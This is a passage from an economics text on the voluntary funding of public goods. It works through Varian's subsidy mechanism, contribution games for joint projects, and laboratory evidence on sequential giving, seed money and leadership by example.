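The rates stop changing when they add up to 1. If they add up to less, a unit that Jon gives costs Iris less than a unit she gives herself. As long as she is giving something, she gains by raising his rate slightly so that he gives instead. If the rates add up to more than 1, Jon's units cost her more than her own, and she gains by cutting his rate slightly and giving everything herself. The same reasoning applies to Jon.

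The two must also want the same total. If Iris wanted more than Jon at the rates on offer, she would provide everything, and Jon could trim his subsidy to her without having to give anything himself. He would gain because she was providing more than he wanted at his price. With *s* as the rate that Iris pays on Jon's gifts and *t* as the rate that Jon pays on hers, Iris wants 10/(1 − *t*) units and Jon wants 8/(1 − *s*). These amounts are equal, and the rates add up to 1, only when

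*s* = 10/18 and *t* = 8/18.

Both people then want 18 units, the efficient amount. Each unit costs Iris 10/18 whether she gives it and collects Jon's subsidy or he gives it and collects hers. So however they divide the 18 units between them, Iris pays 10 in all and Jon pays 8, which is the Lindahl allocation.

Neither person gains by changing their own rate. If Iris raises hers to 60%, Jon gives 20 units and she pays 12 of the cost, so her payoff falls from 18.90 to 17.96. If she lowers it to 50%, Jon wants only 16 units, and she provides all 18 herself at the same net cost as before. Unlike in Lindahl's scheme, nobody can lower their price by understating what the good is worth to them, because each person's price depends on the rate the other sets. The subsidies pass between Iris and Jon, so no money leaves the group.

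Jon may still object, because his payoff is 15.12 with the subsidies and 18.42 when he free rides on Iris's 10 units. He would agree to the rules only if Iris paid him to, or if the alternative were worse for him, for instance because Iris could go first. Compared with giving at the same time, she gains 5.88 and he loses 3.30, so a payment between those amounts would leave both better off.

In 1978, Joel Guttman described a similar game in which each person promises to match the other's gifts. The matching money goes to the public good instead of to the other contributor, but it still lowers the other's price of contributing.

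### Larger groups and what they must know

With three people, this method creates a new free-riding problem. Each person wants the others' contributions to be subsidized but would prefer that someone else pay for the subsidy. Varian addresses this by having one person set each subsidy and a different person pay it.

Suppose Mia joins the group and values the good at 6 ln *G*. Iris now sets the rates at which Jon and Mia subsidise each other's gifts, Jon sets the rates for Iris and Mia, and Mia sets the rates for Iris and Jon. Nobody can lower their own bill by naming a low rate, because the rates they name apply only to other people's payments.

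The efficient amount is now 24 units, and the prices per unit are 10/24 for Iris, 8/24 for Jon and 6/24 for Mia. In equilibrium Jon pays 8/24 of each unit Iris gives and Mia pays 6/24, which leaves Iris to pay 10/24. Iris pays the same 10/24 on each unit Jon or Mia gives. The payments balance even if people name the wrong rates, since every subsidy one person receives comes from another.

The outcome is efficient because the group can't afford any nearby outcome that would be better for all three. Each person can bring about small changes in the others' gifts by changing the rates those others face. If Iris does not bring about a nearby outcome that is better for her, she must be unable to afford it at the prices she faces, and the same is true of Jon and Mia. Their three prices add up to the full cost of a unit, so if none of them can afford their part of the outcome, the group can't afford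 it either. The argument requires that people respond to small changes in their rates.

Under a simpler rule, each person names a single number. Each person's price per unit is the average of the numbers the others name, and everyone pays a penalty equal to the square of the gap between 1 and the sum of the prices. In the example, Iris names 4/24, Jon 8/24 and Mia 12/24. Iris's price is the average of 8/24 and 12/24, which is 10/24, and the three prices add up to 1. Nobody pays a penalty in equilibrium, but if people make mistakes, the penalties take some money out of the group.

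The participants need to know what the good is worth to one another, but the planner who enforces these rules doesn't. Iris can't choose a rate for Jon unless she can work out how many units he will give in response. Varian (1994), in *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities when Agents are Well-Informed*, extends the approach to pollution and other cases in which one person's choices affect another. His mechanism requires people to know the size of the benefits and costs they impose on others, but he also shows that people who know less can reach the efficient outcome by following a simple rule for adjusting their announcements round by round.

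That requirement suits neighbours or business partners better than the donors to a national appeal.

### Laboratory tests

Andreoni and colleagues tested Varian's predictions in the same experiment as the best-shot game. Of their 126 students, 42 played a version in which both members of a pair bought units at the same time, and another 42 played one in which one member bought first. Buying alone, one member of each pair would buy 9 units and the other 8. In theory, the student who would buy 9 alone still buys all 9 when both choose at the same time, but buys none when going first.

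Pairs who chose at the same time bought 8.55 units on average, and pairs who chose in turn bought 7.15. Varian predicts this lower total, but the gap shrank to 0.6 units over the last five rounds. Students split the cost much more evenly than the theory predicts. The two members of a pair bought 4.44 and 4.11 units on average when they chose at the same time, and the first bought 3.12 and the second 4.02 when they chose in turn.

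Students going first tried to free ride in about 27% of the games by buying nothing. In 31% of those games, the second student also bought nothing, giving up $0.35 to deprive the first of $1.14. Under the best-shot rule, only 11% did so. Second students did little to reward generosity. In the 24 games where the first student bought 8 units or more, the median response was to buy nothing.

The predicted difference between the two versions was only one unit, so this was a weak test of whether the order matters. Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009) ran a stronger test with 192 students at the University of Nottingham, reported in *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods*. Each student had 17 tokens per round. A token was worth 50 points if kept, while a token placed in a shared account benefited both members of the pair, one more than the other. The students kept the same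 role for 15 rounds, played with randomly chosen partners, and were paid their earnings from one round, £12.69 on average.

In one set of payoffs, the high-value player would contribute 15 tokens if alone, and the low-value player would contribute 6. The efficient total was 22 or 23 tokens. The theory predicts that the total will drop from 15 to 6 if the high-value player goes first.

| Who goes first | Predicted total | Actual total | High-value player's earnings, predicted and actual | Low-value player's earnings, predicted and actual |
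|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 15 | 14.3 | 1150, 1289 | 1555, 1311 |
| Low-value player | 15 | 13.3 | 1150, 1293 | 1555, 1269 |
| High-value player | 6 | 10.2 | 1340, 1203 | 890, 1228 |

The total was lowest when the high-value player went first. The difference from each of the other two orders was statistically significant, and it persisted in the last five rounds. This is good evidence for Varian's main result, although the drop was less than half as large as predicted.

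His prediction of who contributes did much worse. He predicted that high-value players who went first would give nothing and their partners would give 6 tokens. Instead, the first movers gave about 7.7 on average and their partners gave about 2.5. These first movers earned less than high-value players who chose at the same time as their partners, so going first gave them no advantage.

The payoffs help to explain why. If the high-value player gives nothing, the low-value player earns 890 points by contributing 6 tokens and 850 by contributing none. Refusing therefore lowers the low-value player's earnings by only 40 points, but it lowers the high-value player's by 490. A high-value player who expected a complete refusal more than 39% of the time would do better to contribute 15 tokens alone. Gächter and colleagues found refusals or partial refusals in 9% of games when the high-value player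 went first. When the low-value player went first, the second player gave less than the most profitable amount in 49% of games. Across the two orders, 65% of these low responses followed a first contribution of 0 to 2 tokens. Some may have been mistakes, but they became more common with experience, which suggests that many of the students meant them as punishment.

In the other set of payoffs, the low-value player would contribute only 2 tokens if playing alone. The gap between the players is so large that, in theory, the high-value player contributes 15 tokens in any order. Average totals were about the same in all three orders, at around 14.3. When the high-value player went first, the division was close to the theory, with that player contributing about 13.1 tokens on average and the low-value player about 1.0. When the low-value player went first, the high-value player often refused to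 provide the whole amount, and only 6% of games ended as predicted.

Both players earned more by going second. The high-value player averaged 1321 points when second and 1164 when first, and the low-value player averaged 1373 and 1219. Gächter and colleagues attribute this to people being more willing to punish than to reward. A low-value player who goes first has to fear punishment and so gives something. A high-value player who goes first can give less only if the other player gives more than is profitable, and players rarely do that in return for a large first gift.

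People may not want to go first if doing so brings no advantage. In a companion experiment, Nosenzo and Sefton used the payoffs from the table above and let people choose when to contribute. Most pairs ended up contributing at the same time, either because both wanted to go second or because both waited.

*Endogenous Timing and Income Inequality in the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (Itaya, Mizushima and Kurosaka, 2018) studies the same choice when people have different incomes. In theory, the order makes no difference if incomes are very unequal, because the rich person provides everything. As incomes become more equal, both people want to go first, and they end up giving at the same time. In the experiment, contributions fitted the theory but choices of timing did not. Participants tended to go first when they were relatively poor and second when relatively rich. Itaya and colleagues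 suspect that this choice depended on how people felt about the risk of misjudging what their partner would do.

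## Joint projects that pay only when finished

In Varian's model, every contribution immediately provides some of the good. A payment toward a footbridge benefits no one until the bridge is complete, but it reduces the amount still needed, which changes how the next person responds.

Admati and Perry (1991), in *Joint Projects without Commitment*, studied two partners who take turns paying toward a project that benefits them only when it is finished. The partners can't sign binding contracts. In a contribution game, they don't get their money back if the project is never finished. In a subscription game, they make pledges and pay only if the pledges cover the cost. Admati and Perry found that partners in the contribution game may leave a worthwhile project unfinished, while the subscription game has an efficient outcome.

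### A bridge that costs 10

Suppose Nora and Omar each value a footbridge at 6, and it costs 10. Building it would leave them 2 better off together, but neither would pay for it alone. Nora moves first. Each turn of delay takes 10% off the value of whatever comes later, so a bridge they finish next turn is worth 5.40 to each of them today.

The game has no fixed last turn, so the reasoning starts from a bridge that is nearly finished. A partner who faces a remaining bill of less than 0.60 pays it at once, because paying gives them 6 minus the bill, which is more than the 5.40 they could get at most by waiting for the other to pay.

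When the bill is larger, the outcome depends on what each partner expects of the other. Suppose both expect Omar to pay any remaining bill of up to 6, and expect Nora to leave such a bill to him unless it is 0.60 or less. Nora then pays 4 on her first turn and Omar pays the other 6 on his. She gains 5.40 − 4, or 1.40, and he gains nothing. Omar can't do better by paying only part of the bill and waiting, because Nora will leave the rest to him. Nora can't get her 4 back, so neither partner weighs it in later decisions.

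Samejima (2020), in *Joint Projects with Commitments to the Final Step*, sets out these strategies for partners whose costs rise in proportion to what they pay. The partners finish the bridge if it costs no more than 11.40. Above that, Nora would have to pay more than the 5.40 that getting the bridge next turn is worth to her. They therefore never build a bridge costing between 11.40 and 12, even though it would be worthwhile.

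### Small steps and long delays

When Omar faces the bill of 6, he can instead pay 5.40 and leave 0.60, which Nora will pay on her next turn. He then gets the bridge one turn later, when it is worth 5.40 to him, so he breaks even again. With proportional costs, he is indifferent between the two options.

Admati and Perry's main result concerns costs that rise faster than the payment, as they do for someone who has to borrow to make a large payment. Suppose every payment carries a surcharge of 1% of its square. Building the bridge in a single turn would cost 11, so it is still worthwhile. Omar now strictly prefers to leave the last 0.60 or so to Nora, because that saves him part of his surcharge. The plan with two large payments therefore fails, and the partners can only proceed in small steps.

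The surcharge is small enough to ignore when calculating the size of each payment. The last payment is 0.60. Suppose it is Nora's turn and a payment of *c* would leave 0.60 for Omar. If she pays, he finishes next turn and her payoff is 5.40 − *c*. If she pays nothing, Omar pays *c* instead and she pays the last 0.60 the turn after, so her payoff is worth 0.81 × 5.40, or 4.37, today. She is therefore willing to pay up to 1.03. The same comparison gives each earlier payment.

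| Turn, counting back from the end | Largest payment | Total from that turn to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Second to last | 1.03 | 1.63 |
| Third to last | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Fourth to last | 0.67 | 3.13 |
| Fifth to last | 0.55 | 3.68 |
| Any number of turns | | less than 6 |

Further from the end, each payment is 19% smaller than the one that follows it, because the partners must wait longer for the bridge and it is worth less to them when they pay. Even an endless series of payments would total only 6, so the partners never start the bridge that costs 10, although it is worth 12 to them together.

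They do build a bridge that costs 4, but it takes them six turns. Nora gains 2.00, the same as if she had paid the whole 4 on her first turn, and Omar gains 2.09. Together they would have gained 8 if either had paid the full cost at once. Nora loses as much from the delay as she saves through Omar's payments. This holds whatever the size of the bridge, so the partner whose turn it is always ends up with 6 minus the amount still missing. If more than 6 is missing, that amount would be negative, so nobody pays.

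Rouillon (2017), in *Dynamic contribution to a Public Good with Constant Returns to Scale Technology*, studied people who work on a project continuously at a constant cost per unit. In the equilibrium he describes, a large enough group abandons any project that costs more than it is worth to a single member, however many members would benefit.

Steeply rising costs reduce the loss, because spreading the work over several turns then lowers its total cost. Suppose the bridge needs 10 units of work and doing *c* units in one turn costs *c*²/10, so doing everything at once would cost 10. Nora and Omar finish in four turns and gain 6.52 between them. A planner would have them finish in three turns and gain 6.73.

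The small steps also depend on the partners being alike. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel showed in 2003 that when costs are proportional and one partner values the project more, the only equilibrium is the plan with at most two large payments. Suppose Nora values the bridge at 5 and Omar at 7. She pays 3 and he pays 7, so she gains 1.50 and he gains nothing. If Omar moved first, he would pay nothing on that turn and the same two payments would follow. He gains nothing because he values the bridge more. Nora would never pay 7 for a bridge worth 5 to her, so he has to pay it or go without. The partners still don't build a bridge costing between 11.50 and 12, but this range shrinks to nothing as they become more patient.

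### Pledges instead of payments

In the contribution game, money that Omar has already paid doesn't reduce what he will pay next. He still gains 6 if the bridge is finished, so he will pay up to 6 more, and Nora can take advantage of that. In the subscription game, he owes what he has pledged only if the bridge goes ahead. If he has pledged 5, he gains only 1 from a finished bridge and will pledge at most 1 more, so Nora has much less reason to wait for him.

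Suppose Nora and Omar, who again each value the bridge at 6, take turns making pledges that they can't withdraw. They are now bargaining over how to share the gain of 2. Nora pledges 4.95 and Omar pledges the remaining 5.05, so she gains 1.05 and he gains 0.95. Omar could instead pledge only 4.95 and leave the last 0.10 for Nora. He would then gain 1.05, but a turn later, and the delay would reduce its value to him to 0.95, so he has no reason to hold out. The project goes ahead on the second turn, as soon as both have had a turn to pledge. Real fundraisers often run drives like this, and some offer a bonus on top of the refund if the drive fails.

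Samejima considers a combination of the two games. Before anyone pays, a partner may promise to make the last payment, up to a stated amount, once that payment would complete the project. Partners cannot recover any other payment. If only Nora can make such a promise, she promises 4 and pays nothing on her first turn. Omar pays 6 on the next turn, and she then pays her 4. She gains 1.80 instead of the 1.40 she gained by paying in advance, and he gains nothing. If only Omar can make the promise, he promises 4, Nora pays 6 at once, and he gains the whole 2. In both cases, the promise leaves the other partner with a bill they are just willing to pay. If both can promise, both gain, and the one who moves second gains more. A promise from one partner is enough to get any worthwhile project of this kind built.

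### Stopping as a punishment

In 2000, Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews responded to Admati and Perry with a more optimistic account of contributing in small steps. In their game, everyone may contribute in every round and sees only the total. The players follow a schedule of small contributions, and all stop contributing if the total falls behind it.

Suppose Pia and Quinn are paying for a coastal path that needs 10 units. Each unit costs the payer 1 and immediately gives each of them 0.60, because every stretch is useful to walk on. The payer's immediate net cost is therefore 0.40 per unit. When the path is complete, it joins two villages, and Pia and Quinn each gain another 1.20.

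If Quinn and Pia have only one round, they can't split the cost equally. Paying 5 would cost Quinn 2 after his own benefit from the path and bring him a completion gain of only 1.20, so he would keep his money, and so would Pia.

With two rounds, Pia and Quinn can each pay 2.50 per round. In the last round, paying has a net cost of 1 and secures the 1.20 for finishing. In the first round, Quinn could save 1 by paying nothing, but Pia would then pay nothing in the second. He would lose the 1.50 he gets from her second payment and the 0.20 he gains by making his own second payment. He ends up with 2.20 if he keeps to the schedule and 1.50 if he skips the first payment. Pia's threat to stop is credible because 7.50 would still be missing after he skipped that payment, and paying all of it herself would have a net cost of 3 and bring her only 1.20.

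The payment schedule works because the benefit jumps at completion. Without that jump, nobody pays in the last round, so there is nothing to lose by skipping the round before, and so on back to the first. If there is no last round, Pia and Quinn can still contribute without the jump, with each payment a quarter smaller than the one before. They would pay 1.25 each in the first round and 0.94 in the second, and the project would come ever closer to completion without reaching it. These figures assume that each round of delay takes 10% off later benefits. If Pia and Quinn were much less patient, the future payments would be worth too little to keep them to the schedule.

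Marx and Matthews show that partners can come close to finishing such projects when they have a long time to pay, care about the project about equally, and are patient or can pay at short intervals. They do not need to know who fell short, since everyone stops paying whoever it was. But Pia and Quinn could also both pay nothing from the start, because neither would finish the path alone. The schedule works only if they expect each other to follow it. Admati and Perry's partners can't use this threat, because their game allows only one course of play.

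Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2007), in *Giving Little by Little*, tested this explanation in the laboratory. They compared games that let people give only once with games that let them give over several rounds, both with and without a jump in benefit at completion. In another version, people gave over several rounds but could not respond to what the others had given. Groups gave more when they had several rounds, as Marx and Matthews predict, but the increase did not depend on the jump or on whether people could respond to one another.

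This is evidence that collecting money in stages works, but not for the theory's explanation of why. If the threat of stopping had caused the extra giving, that giving should have disappeared when nobody could carry out the threat. In Erev and Rapoport's experiment, by contrast, what people saw did affect the result, perhaps because each player decided only once and a refusal was final.

### Why payments rise near the end

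*Strategic Complementarity in the Dynamic Private Provision of a Discrete Public Good* (Kessing 2007) shows that when a project provides a benefit only when finished, a contribution today leads people to contribute more later, because it brings the benefit closer and makes the next contribution worth more. When a good instead grows with every contribution, people give less after others give more. Even with all-or-nothing projects, people contribute too little overall, and they finish projects late or abandon some worthwhile ones.

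In *Getting the Ball Rolling*, Yildirim (2006) describes this as a conflict between wanting to leave the work to others and wanting to encourage them. A small version of his game shows both motives. A project needs several steps, and a step is complete once at least one person has worked on it. At the start of each round, each person privately learns their cost of working in that round, which is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. The finished project is worth 1 to each person, and each round of delay reduces that value by 10%.

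| Steps left | Chance that a person works in a round, alone | Chance that each person works, with one partner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9% | 11% |
| 3 | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | 26% | 17% |
| 1 | 35% | 20% |

In both columns people work more as the end approaches. A partner makes each person work harder when four steps are left, but less hard when fewer remain. Early on, someone working alone has little hope of finishing, and a partner makes an early step worth taking. Near the end, the benefit is close whoever does the work, so each person is tempted to let the other do it. Yildirim proves that this pattern holds generally when more people join a group. He also finds that groups relying on voluntary contributions tend to be smaller than would be best, and that data on open-source software projects partly support his conclusions.

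*Giving at the close* reports on a laboratory game and a real fundraising drive in which religious Jewish students gave toward sustainable supplies for their campus synagogue. Contributions rose over time and were larger when the good was worth more, as the theory predicts. In the laboratory game, people gave more than predicted.

### Groups with unequal stakes

Many projects bring together groups that care about the result to different degrees. Junior researchers, for instance, may gain more from a publication than their senior colleagues do. Iaryczower, Oliveros and Parihar (2023), in *Collaboration Between and Within Groups*, model two such groups working on a project that yields a benefit only when finished. In each round, one randomly chosen person may do as much work as they like at a constant cost per unit. Members of the same group have the same stake.

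Everyone is tempted to leave the work to colleagues who would benefit equally. Suppose the finished project gives each person 1 per round from then on, a unit of work costs 1, and payoffs lose 10% of their value with each round of delay. If people expect whoever gets the next turn to finish the job, someone who gets half the turns will finish it themselves if no more than 1.82 units of work remain. Someone who gets one turn in eight will do so only if no more than 1.13 remain, because if they wait, somebody else will probably do the work.

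When the project is nearly done, the juniors, who want it more, will finish it outright. The seniors know this, so at a certain distance from the end they do nothing. If a senior is randomly picked at that point, the project stalls until a junior gets a turn.

Further from the end, the two groups alternate, with one moving the project forward while the other does nothing. Finishing the project takes work from the juniors, and expecting that work makes them less eager than the seniors to work on the stage before. Once the juniors' final stretch of work is long enough to cancel out the difference in stakes, the stakes no longer affect who works on earlier stages. The larger group, or the one whose members get more turns, takes several stages in a row.

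The expected delay grows faster than the size of the project, and teams leave some worthwhile projects unfinished even when everyone is very patient. But a team made up of two equally large groups with different stakes can complete larger projects than a team of identical people, even if the difference is tiny. It also finishes large projects sooner, though a uniform team with many patient members finishes small ones sooner. Olson had suggested that groups with unequal interests would come closer to the efficient amount, and Iaryczower and colleagues confirm this for projects of this kind. The advantage of unequal stakes disappears as the groups become very large. Two people with different stakes finish the project in two large steps, as Compte and Jehiel found.

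Partners with different abilities may also disagree about how much to build. Bowen, Georgiadis and Lambert (2019), in *Collective Choice in Dynamic Public Good Provision*, find that the more efficient of two partners prefers a smaller project. As the work proceeds, the efficient partner wants to shrink the project further and the other wants to expand it, so both may want to change a plan they agreed on at the start.

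### Paying into an account while the work continues

Partners who work continuously can reach the efficient outcome if they pay into a common savings account. Cvitanić and Georgiadis (2016), in *Achieving Efficiency in Dynamic Contribution Games*, assume that each partner can see the project's progress but not how hard the others are working.

Suppose two partners are developing a product that needs 10 units of work. The finished product is worth 9, which they will share equally. Both discount the future at 4% a year, and working at rate *a* costs a partner *a*²/2 a year.

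| | Each partner's rate of work, start to finish | Years to finish | Each partner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's choice | 0.40 to 0.60 | 10.1 | 2.00 |
| Partners on their own | 0.21 to 0.35 | 18.2 | 1.70 |

On their own, the partners work too little because each receives only half of the value their work creates. They also do too much of their work early, because bringing the project closer to completion makes the other partner work harder later. In this example, the present value of each partner's marginal cost of effort should stay at 0.40 throughout, but it starts at 0.21 and falls to 0.17.

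Under Cvitanić and Georgiadis's rule, each partner pays into an account that earns 4% interest. The payment rises as the project progresses, from 0.16 a year at the start to 0.26 at the end, when the account holds 5. The account and the product are then worth 14 together, and each partner receives 7.

Each partner pays the cost of the other's efficient work, plus a constant 0.08 a year, and so bears the cost of both people's work. Finishing gives a partner the reward of 7 and ends the constant payment, which would be worth 2 if it went on forever. Together these make 9, the full value of the product. Each partner therefore faces the same costs and benefit as the planner and chooses the planner's rate of work. The payments rise with progress, so a partner who rushes ahead to encourage the other raises the payments for both, which removes the incentive to do too much early.

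No money leaves the group as long as everyone does the efficient amount of work. If the partners finish late, the account has grown too large and they must destroy the excess. Otherwise, each could gain by slowing down and letting the account grow. They must also commit to keeping this rule, even when destroying money will look foolish to both. Cvitanić and Georgiadis prove that no rule of this type can be efficient if the partners always share out everything in the account.

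Each partner in the example needs savings of at least 1.67 at the start to cover the payments, and the amount rises with the size of the group. A partner who runs out of cash loses their reward. That reward can't go to the other partners, because they might then slow the project down to bankrupt a colleague. The payments don't have to be in cash. Cvitanić and Georgiadis compare them to the pay startup founders give up when they work for less than they could earn elsewhere in return for shares.

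Partners with no savings can use a version whose payments depend on the date. In the example, the efficient completion date is 10.1 years away, and a partner who finishes by then receives 4.50, half the value of the product. After that date the reward falls, at first by about 0.36 a year, so nobody gains by working slowly. The partners pay into the account only while the project is ahead of schedule, which discourages them from rushing early on. Nobody pays anything if everyone works at the efficient rate.

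This version depends on knowing exactly how far the project should have come at each date. If progress depends partly on luck, partners can fall behind schedule without shirking. Cvitanić and Georgiadis find a rule that still brings about efficient work, but its payments balance only on average. An outsider has to cover any shortfall and keep any surplus, and both the outsider and the partners need unlimited cash, because bad luck can last any length of time. Whoever sets the payments must also know what effort costs each partner and what the project is worth.

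## Why an early gift can raise later ones

Fundraisers can rarely hold donors to a schedule of payments, but they choose whom to ask first and what to tell everyone else. When a charity publicly launches a capital campaign, which raises money for a building or equipment, it usually announces a large gift it has already secured, known as seed money. *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (List and Lucking-Reiley, 2002) quotes a manual that advises waiting until donors have pledged 40 to 50% of the goal before the public launch.

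Varian's model gives no reason to collect gifts in turn, because in the model doing so never raises the total and may lower it. Lise Vesterlund has pointed out that the puzzle remains even if early donors can give again later, because the total then only matches what people give when everyone gives at once. Economists have looked for an explanation in the fixed costs of projects, in what early donors know, and in people's willingness to return generosity.

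### Fixed costs

In 1998 James Andreoni pointed out that many projects have fixed costs. A clinic, for example, needs a building before any other gift is useful. Bracha, Menietti and Vesterlund (2009), in *Seeds to Succeed*, turned his argument into a two-person game.

Rosa and Sam can each buy up to 10 units of a public good. The first three units a person buys cost $0.40 each, the next four $0.70 and the last three $1.10. Every unit either of them buys is worth $0.50 to each. Without a fixed cost, both buy 3 units whatever the other does, because a fourth would cost the buyer $0.70 and return only $0.50. A planner would have them buy 7 each, since a unit is worth $1.00 to the two together.

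Now suppose that the good yields nothing unless the total reaches 6 units. If Sam buys nothing, Rosa would have to pay $3.30 for all 6 units and would get back $3.00, so she buys nothing either. Nobody giving is therefore an equilibrium, but so is each buying 3 units and gaining $1.80. If they decide at the same time, nothing ensures they will reach the better equilibrium.

If Rosa goes first and Sam sees what she buys, she can make sure that he finishes the job.

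| Rosa buys | Sam's best reply | Rosa's gain | Sam's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | 5 | $2.60 | $0.40 |
| 2 | 4 | $2.20 | $1.10 |
| 3 | 3 | $1.80 | $1.80 |

Rosa buys 1 unit. Sam then pays $2.60 for the other 5, because that gets him a return of $3.00. Showing him her purchase removes the equilibrium in which nobody gives, but it also lets her leave most of the cost to him. Andreoni's argument explains why a charity would announce an early gift, but not why early gifts are so large.

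The argument applies only to fixed costs of a certain size. If the good needed just 4 units, one person would pay $1.90 for all 4 to get back $2.00, so the two would never both give nothing. If half the fixed cost were more than each person got back from the good, nobody would give, whatever the order.

A public appeal is harder, because many donors decide without seeing one another's gifts. Suppose ten households would each pay up to 150 for a village hall roof that costs 1,000. A seed gift of 400 leaves 600 to raise. No household would pay 600 alone, so nobody giving is still an equilibrium. That changes only when the seed gift exceeds 850, because any one household would then rather pay the rest than go without the roof. Andreoni's argument therefore implies that donors may give nothing until the seed money passes a critical amount, after which they complete the project.

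### Paying to prove that a project is good

Donors may also hold back because they don't know whether a project is any good. Someone who does know could tell them, but donors have reason to doubt the advice if that person gains from their gifts. Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, studied how a leader in this position can persuade followers who are free to ignore the leader. According to the summary in *Leading the Ignorant*, the leader does this by example, visibly working harder when the return is high.

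Suppose Tara and Umar share equally whatever their project earns, and only Tara knows whether the project is good or poor. A unit of work earns 4 if the project is good and 2 if it is poor, so each of them receives 2 or 1 per unit. Doing *e* units of work costs a person *e*²/2. If Umar also knew the quality, each would do 2 units on a good project and 1 on a poor one.

Umar can't learn whether the project is good from what she says, because she would call every project good. If the project is poor and she says so, they each do 1 unit and her payoff is 1.50. If she calls it good and he believes her, he does 2 units and her payoff is 2.50.

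She can convince him that the project is good by working first, provided she does enough. Suppose he accepted 2 units of work as proof. On a poor project, she could do 2 units, get him to do 2, and end up with 4 − 2 = 2.00. This is more than the 1.50 she gets without fooling him, so 2 units are not reliable proof. She stops gaining from fooling him only when she has to do about 2.41 units. On a good project, doing that much is worthwhile because her payoff is 5.91, compared with 4.00 if she does 2 units and he thinks the project is poor.

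A given amount of work costs Tara the same on either project, but Umar's response earns her twice as much on a good one, so he can take her work as a sign that the project is good. If a sponsor paid Tara for her effort, she would do 2.41 units on a poor project too, and Umar would be right to ignore it. Yu and Kocher (2020), in *Leading by example in a public goods experiment with benefit heterogeneity*, cite experiments that fit this reasoning, in which leaders had little influence when they were well paid for leading or when setting a good example cost them nothing.

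Having to prove the project's quality also reduces Tara's free riding. She does 2.41 units on a good project instead of the 2 she would do if Umar knew its quality, which is closer to the efficient 4. Their combined payoff is 12.74, compared with 12 if both had known from the start. Tara's payoff is 0.09 lower and Umar's is 0.83 higher.

Vesterlund (2003) applied this idea to charities. Donors are unsure how good a charity is, and one who has found out persuades the others to give by making a large first gift. To be convincing, the first donor has to give more than they would need to if everyone already knew the charity was good, which explains why seed gifts are large. The explanation requires that the first donor knows more than the others, and that the others know this and can see the gift.

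### Returning generosity

Some people give more simply because others have given. A leader gains from giving first only if such people match the gift closely enough. Yu and Kocher put students into groups of four for ten rounds. Each student had 20 tokens per round, worth 1 point each if kept. A token given to the group earned 0.4 points for each of two members and 0.8 points for each of the other two. A member who receives 0.4 loses 0.6 on each token given, so leading with an extra token benefits that member only if the three followers respond by adding more than 1.5 tokens in total, an average of more than half a token each. For a member who receives 0.8, more than a quarter of a token in total is enough.

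All members knew these returns, so they could learn nothing about the good's value from a leader's gift. Groups with an appointed leader did not give statistically significantly more than groups that decided all at once. When Yu and Kocher pooled the groups led by both kinds of member, the increase was only marginally significant. Followers tended to give more when the leader gave more, but less than the leader did. When the leader received 0.8 points per token, followers who received 0.4 gave less in return than the follower who also received 0.8, perhaps because the two kinds of member had different ideas of a fair share.

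In another version, students could volunteer to lead. Volunteers who received only 0.4 points per token raised contributions significantly, but their followers exploited them, and these leaders volunteered less as the rounds went on. Groups without a volunteer gave very little.

Earlier experiments are just as divided. Yu and Kocher list five studies in which leading by example raised contributions and six in which the effect was weak or statistically insignificant. Almost all of them found that followers gave more when the leader did, so reciprocity seems to be real, but it is often too weak to raise total contributions.

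### Seed money in the laboratory

Bracha and colleagues used Rosa and Sam's game to test Andreoni's explanation. At the University of Pittsburgh, 224 students played 14 rounds, each with a new random partner, and were paid for three of them. In every pair, one student decided first. The versions of the game differed only in whether the follower saw the leader's choice before deciding. Some pairs had no fixed cost, some had a fixed cost of 6 units, and some had a fixed cost of 8.

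With a fixed cost of 8 units, the theory predicts that the leader buys 2 and the follower buys 6. If the leader bought only 1, the follower would pay $4.00 for the other 7 and get back exactly $4.00, so the follower might not buy them. A leader who wants to be sure of covering the fixed cost therefore buys 2.

| Fixed cost | Units bought per student when followers could see the leader's choice | Pairs that secured the good | Effect on earnings |
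|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.54, up from 2.87 | Does not apply | Up 6% |
| 6 units | 3.16, down from about 4.1 | Over 80% with or without seeing | Down 4% |
| 8 units | About the same | 76%, up from 40% | Up 27% |

The figures for earnings come from Menietti (2011), in *Investigations into Charitable Fundraising*, which contains a later version of the study.

The result for 8 units supports Andreoni. When followers couldn't see the leader's choice, a third of all students bought nothing, and others bought some units but missed the total. Letting followers see the choice solved both problems. Students spent no more on average, but they wasted much less.

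With a fixed cost of 6, students rarely failed to cover it even when they couldn't see their partner's choice, because they often bought all 6 units themselves as insurance against the partner buying nothing. Suppose a student thinks there is a 60% chance that the partner buys nothing and a 40% chance that the partner buys 3. Buying nothing or 3 units has an expected gain of zero, while buying 6 has an expected gain of $0.30. Buying 6 is the best of the three whenever the chance that the partner buys nothing is between 40% and 80%. Seeing the leader's choice removed the need for this insurance, so contributions fell. With a fixed cost of 8, buying the whole amount costs $5.10, and no belief of this kind makes it worthwhile.

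Without a fixed cost, the theory predicts that everyone buys 3 units in either version, so reciprocity probably explains the rise. Followers bought 2.99 units on average when the leader bought 3 or fewer, and 3.80 when the leader bought more. Between 3 and 7 units, followers bought about 0.29 more for each extra unit the leader bought. Leaders would have profited only if followers had added more than 0.40, so generous leaders raised the total at their own expense. Totals fell in the earlier tests of Varian's model, where the first mover had a strong reason to hold back, but here buying 3 units was best for everyone in any order.

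Followers also punished leaders who gave too little. When the pair needed 6 units and the leader bought 1, the pair failed to provide the good 40% of the time, even though refusing cost the follower $0.40. When the pair needed 8 units and the leader bought 2, they failed only 20% of the time. Refusing then cost the follower $0.70, and two units out of eight may have seemed less unfair than one out of six. Leaders earned about $1 more per round than followers when the pair needed 8 units, but had no significant advantage when it needed 6. Bracha and colleagues suggest that fundraisers set targets for the seed gift's share of the goal because of this risk of refusal.

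The students knew exactly what the good was worth, so the experiment couldn't test whether early gifts work by proving a project's quality.

### A university's appeal by post

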